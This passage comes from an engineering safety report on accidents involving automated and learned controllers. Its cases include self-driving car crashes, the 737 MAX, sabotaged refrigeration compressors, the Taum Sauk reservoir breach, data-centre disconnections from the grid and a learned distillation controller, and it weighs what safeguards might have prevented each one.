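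Companies and regulators still need estimates of frequency to decide how to respond. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might otherwise recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that an uncorrected 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

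Conclusions about what would have prevented an accident are less certain than the sequence of events. Volvo, Uber and Waymo each supplied simulations of their own products, and each had an interest in the result. The following judgements rest mainly on the recorded events:

| Case | Role of learned components | Decisive factor |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Probably the changing classifications | Organisation: Uber relied on one poorly supervised operator after disabling another safeguard |
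| Cruise | Prediction of the pedestrian's path, and probably the loss of tracking | Perception for the dragging, made worse by a rule that moved the car at once |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | Not yet established | Undecided: fast braking reduced the harm, but the approach speed may have been too high |
| Boeing 737 MAX | None | Organisation: Boeing accepted a single sensor because it overestimated how fast pilots would respond |
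| Industrial robots | Rare or unrecorded | Usually organisation, especially safeguards during maintenance |
| TruDi | Unknown | Cannot be determined from the reports |

Speed alone rarely decided the outcome. The Uber operator had more than 5 seconds in which an attentive person could probably have acted, and the Lion Air crew fought MCAS for several minutes. The Cruise pullover comes closest to being a problem of speed alone, because no remote worker could have intervened in a twentieth of a second. But the car did not need to act that quickly, and a rule that made it wait would have had little downside.

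## Equipment damage and environmental harm: what is documented

Automated driving has damaged a lot of property, including the vehicles in Avride's crashes in Texas. For chemical plants, factories and power grids, there seems to be no well-documented case in which a learned component's decision wrecked equipment or released a pollutant. Attackers or conventional automation caused the known cases of automated damage in industry, but these cases show ways a learned controller could do the same.

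### What the incident records contain

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes 988 incidents sorted into risk categories, but these categories are poorly suited to incidents at industrial plants. "Environmental harm" refers mainly to the energy that data centres use and the footprint of AI hardware. If a learned controller spilled solvent into a river, the incident would fit better under "lack of capability or robustness", which holds 253 incidents. The category counts therefore cannot show how many incidents, if any, involved a ruined pump or a polluted river.

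In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. The article mainly covers an October laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which AI models reached industrial equipment within minutes and people approved every physical action.

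AI has also helped real attackers look for industrial targets. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, in which an attacker's AI model identified a gateway to the industrial systems of Monterrey's water utility. The attempt to get through the gateway failed. If it had succeeded, any damage would have counted as an attack.

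### Why the absence of cases is weak evidence

Plants have no public duty to report AI involvement comparable to the US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles. They often have to report a serious injury or a large spill to a regulator, but they can usually do so without describing how the controller was built. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary and does not fill this gap. Specialist investigators such as the US Chemical Safety Board examine only a small share of accidents, usually the worst ones.

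Smaller damage is even less likely to become public. If a learned controller wears out a pump in six months instead of five years, the company replaces the pump and has little reason to publish anything. The maintenance staff may not suspect the controller.

Suppose 200 plants each let a learned controller operate equipment, and each controller damages something once every ten years, for a total of 20 cases a year. If one case in ten leads to a public report, and one report in ten identifies the learned controller as the cause, the public will learn of one case every five years on average. Someone who searched three years of records would have about a 55 percent chance of finding no such case.

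The absence of cases could also mean that the controllers are safe, or that very few plants have given AI any control authority, as Coldicutt and colleagues' review suggests. The records are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. A better reporting rule could copy the one for vehicles and cover any serious damage that happens while a learned component has control authority, whatever the suspected cause. Each report would need to include the model's version and the commands it sent.

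### Destroyed compressors at a food plant, 2026

A human intruder sabotaged the refrigeration system at a food plant in Israel, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*. In May 2026, refrigeration engineers went to the plant because its cold rooms and freezers were warming up. They expected a mechanical failure but found that the intruder had changed the refrigeration controllers' target values and safety limits, switched the motorised valves to manual and fixed them open. The intruder had also changed the login details, locking the engineers out of the central controller. The security company Profero, which handled the response, attributed the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state.

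The plant used carbon dioxide as its refrigerant. Refrigeration compressors are built to compress gas, and liquid hardly compresses. With the valves open, liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and damaged three of them beyond repair. The system's relief valves vented carbon dioxide into the air. The engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the old ones.

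The intruder used ordinary commands of the kind a refrigeration engineer sends during maintenance, and no malicious program ran on the controllers. A safeguard that checks only whether a command has the right format and comes from a valid account would have let them all through. To stop them, it would have had to predict how an open valve affects the compressor.

A learned controller with authority over the same valves could send the same commands by mistake. Suppose engineers trained it on years of the plant's data to save electricity. The data would contain no examples of what happens when liquid gets into the compressors, because operators had always kept it out. The controller might find that opening a valve slightly further saves power, and keep opening it. It would probably do less harm than the intruder did, since saving electricity wouldn't require locking the engineers out, and they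 could take over once they noticed.

The compressors lacked an effective, independent stop. A sensor at the inlet can detect when the incoming gas is close to turning liquid and cut the motor through its own wiring, which no network command can override. If the plant had such a stop, it did not protect the three compressors. The relief valves did open, but they keep pipes and vessels from bursting by releasing the contents, and they cannot keep liquid out of a compressor. The refrigerant released here was carbon dioxide, which is fairly mild, but an ammonia plant would have released a toxic gas.

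The plant also had an older refrigeration system, where the intruder changed only target values, alarms and limits. The engineers restored it the same night. This somewhat supports letting AI adjust targets while a conventional controller operates the valves, although the older system may have had less time to go wrong before the engineers arrived.

Help Net Security argues that such attacks are rare because few attackers know enough about a particular process to wreck it. Another group wrote malware for Israeli water plants that deleted itself because of a programming error and never opened a valve. A lack of knowledge protects much less against a learned controller, which already has permission to operate the equipment and can send a harmful command without understanding it.

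### An overfilled reservoir, 2005

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri stores energy by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir, then releases the water to generate electricity. Before dawn on 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir. Water ran over the wall and washed out part of the dam, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The engineering magazine ENR reported that more than a billion gallons went down the mountain, knocked a house off its foundation and injured three children. The flood devastated much of a state park, according to the Southeast Missourian, a local newspaper.

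The station's automation was conventional. The pumps had automatic stops, and operators started and stopped them remotely from a control centre elsewhere in the state. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) investigated the technical causes of the breach for the federal energy regulator in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*. The trouble began in 2004, when the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to stop leaks. New water-level sensors hung in plastic pipes, which the installers did not bolt to the concrete because the bolts would have pierced the liner. The flow from the pumps bent the pipes and pulled the sensors upwards. A sensor closer to the surface measures less pressure, so the readings were too low.

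Staff knew something was wrong. In late September 2005, two of them saw water within four inches of the top of the wall, and in October a colleague mentioned in an email that the pipes had moved. AmerenUE lowered the automatic stop by 2 feet, to 1,594 feet above sea level. The lowest part of the wall was at 1,597 feet, so the new setting allowed for readings up to 3 feet too low. On 13 December, the day before the breach, the readings were about 4.2 feet too low.

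| Level | Height above sea level |
|---|---|
| Reading when the operator stopped the last pump | 1,593.7 ft |
| Automatic stop for the last pump | 1,594 ft |
| Lowest part of the wall | 1,597.0 ft |
| Lower backup probe | about 1,597.4 ft |
| Highest water level, as estimated afterwards | about 1,597.4 to 1,597.7 ft |
| Upper backup probe | about 1,597.6 ft |

The first pump stopped automatically at 4:39 a.m. The operator stopped the second by hand at 5:15, just before it would have stopped automatically, based on the same false reading. Hendron and colleagues estimate that water began to run over the wall at about 5:07. In the 28 minutes between the first pump stopping and the overflow, the second pump raised the water by only about a foot every 15 minutes, so anyone who knew the true level would have had time to prevent the flood.

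The backup system had two probes that were supposed to stop the pumps when water touched them. Someone had raised them above the lowest part of the wall, so the reservoir would overflow before either got wet. At first either probe could stop the pumps, but by 2005 AmerenUE had changed the logic so that both had to be wet for a full minute. This reduced needless stops from waves but made the backup much less likely to work.

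The main sensors also had a common-cause failure. The reservoir's displayed level was the average of several sensor readings, but all the sensors were in pipes on the same loose supports. When the pipes moved, the readings fell together, so averaging did not correct the error.

A learned model scheduling the pumps to store as much energy as possible would have used the same low readings, and its objective would have favored filling the reservoir to the limit every night. If engineers had retrained it on the autumn's data, it would have learned to treat the false levels as normal.

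A model that looked for faults might have helped. On the evening of 13 December, both pumps ran for 12 minutes and the displayed level should have risen by about 2 feet, but it stayed flat. That morning, a pressure gauge in the power station had disagreed with the reservoir sensors by 4.2 feet. The gauge is less precise and is unreliable while the pumps are running, but between pumping runs it could have exposed an error that large. A few lines of conventional code could have checked whether the level rose during pumping and whether the gauge agreed with the sensors.

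The reservoir also had no spillway, a channel that carries surplus water away safely. One large enough for the pumps' flow would have drained the surplus regardless of the sensor readings. Hendron and colleagues compare Taum Sauk with Cabin Creek, a Colorado reservoir from the same period that also lacked a spillway. Operators once overfilled Cabin Creek too, but its dam survived, probably because the builders had used cleaner rock, compacted it well and given the dam a gentler slope. Spillways and stronger dams give protection even when measurements are wrong, so they are valuable whether a person, a timer or a neural network controls the pumps.

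### Data centres that left the grid together

The third case also involved fixed rules. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load disappeared from the grid. Data centres train and run AI models, among other things, but no AI model made the decision to disconnect. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains what happened. (NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.)

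When a fault trips a power line, automatic equipment usually switches the line back on after a short wait, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault did not clear, so each attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit. The voltage nearby dropped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

Data centres have batteries to cover such dips, but many were also set to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay on it until somebody reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at that moment. Most of it stayed disconnected for hours.

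The rule is reasonable for one building, since repeated dips can be a sign of worse trouble and the batteries last only a short time. It becomes a common-cause failure when dozens of buildings on the same part of the grid use it. Losing so much demand at once raises the grid's frequency and voltage, and a large enough rise can damage equipment. In 2024 the rise was small. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks that had been raising it, and NERC found no serious consequences.

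A larger event of the same kind occurred in the same region on 22 July 2026. A cable came loose from its fitting, probably because of badly tightened bolts, and the resulting faults caused data centres to switch 2,970 megawatts of demand off the grid. This raised the voltage, which led other data centres to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. PJM, which runs the grid there, put the total at about 3,800 megawatts. According to the preliminary timeline in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), the second group disconnected 67 seconds after the first, which gave operators little chance of preventing the second loss. The grid regained its balance within nine minutes, again without significant harm.

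If each data centre used a learned model to decide when to disconnect from the grid, a good model might keep the site connected through harmless dips and disconnect it only when its equipment was at risk. But if many sites bought the same product, they would all make the same mistakes, as Waymo's cars did. The trigger for disconnecting would also be harder to find. NERC discovered the counting rule by talking to the owners, who could state it in one sentence. With a learned model, grid planners would have to test its response to thousands of simulated disturbances and repeat the tests after each update.

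The missing safeguard was a ride-through requirement, which would have obliged data centres to stay connected during short disturbances. Data centres were not subject to NERC's reliability standards in either year. The federal energy regulator has ordered NERC to submit a first set of rules for them by 31 December 2026, but Wharton does not expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027. PJM points out that the electronics in wind and solar farms also used to disconnect during minor disturbances.

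A small change to the counting rule could have kept the sites on the grid in 2024. No one-minute period contained more than four dips, so a limit of five would never have been reached. The sites' batteries would have had to cover a few more dips. Sites could also use different limits, so that they disconnect in smaller groups and give the grid time to adjust.

### Learned controllers in working plants

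Some plants have let learned controllers operate equipment directly. In early 2022, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let one run part of a distillation process for 35 days. Distillation separates liquids by their boiling points. Experienced operators had adjusted the valves for this part of the process by hand because it was too complicated for the existing automatic controls. The controller had learned by trial and error in a simulator. It had to keep the product pure and the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible.

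The plant later became part of ENEOS Materials, which adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. Yokogawa reported that the controller used about 40 percent less steam than manual control and cut carbon dioxide emissions by a similar amount. If that figure is right, the best-known learned controller in a chemical plant has reduced environmental harm.

The plant kept its conventional safeguards, so its safety record reflects the controller, the safeguards and the operators together. The results also come from the company that sells the controller. An outsider would want to know how often operators took over or a safeguard acted, because a controller that needed intervention every week could have the same accident-free record as one that never needed it.

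The trial was also short as evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 35 days without a dangerous failure support a claim of at most one failure in 280 hours. A full year would raise that to one in about 2,900 hours. A single plant would have to run for about 34 years without a dangerous failure to support a claim of one in 100,000 hours, where the SIL 1 band begins. ENEOS does not need the controller to be that reliable as long as the separate safeguards work.

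### Gartner's forecast for 2028

The research and advisory company Gartner has warned that a misconfigured AI system could shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. This forecast is an opinion, and it cannot turn out to be wrong because Gartner says only that a shutdown "could" happen. The account in Voice&Data, an Indian technology magazine, includes no data, method or probability, and the report behind the forecast is for Gartner's clients.

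The public account describes a plausible mechanism, in which a model that balances supply and demand mistakes ordinary changes in demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. For a rough sense of scale, shared automatic reactions in the Virginia events removed almost 4 percent of PJM's load in about a minute, and the grid kept running. A national shutdown would need a much larger error, or a grid that was already under strain.

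Gartner recommends an override that lets authorised operators take control from the AI, and a full simulated copy of the system for testing changes before they are installed. The override would have been useful at Taum Sauk, where people had 28 minutes to act, if they had also had a correct reading. Testing is likely to matter more for a failure that spreads in 67 seconds.
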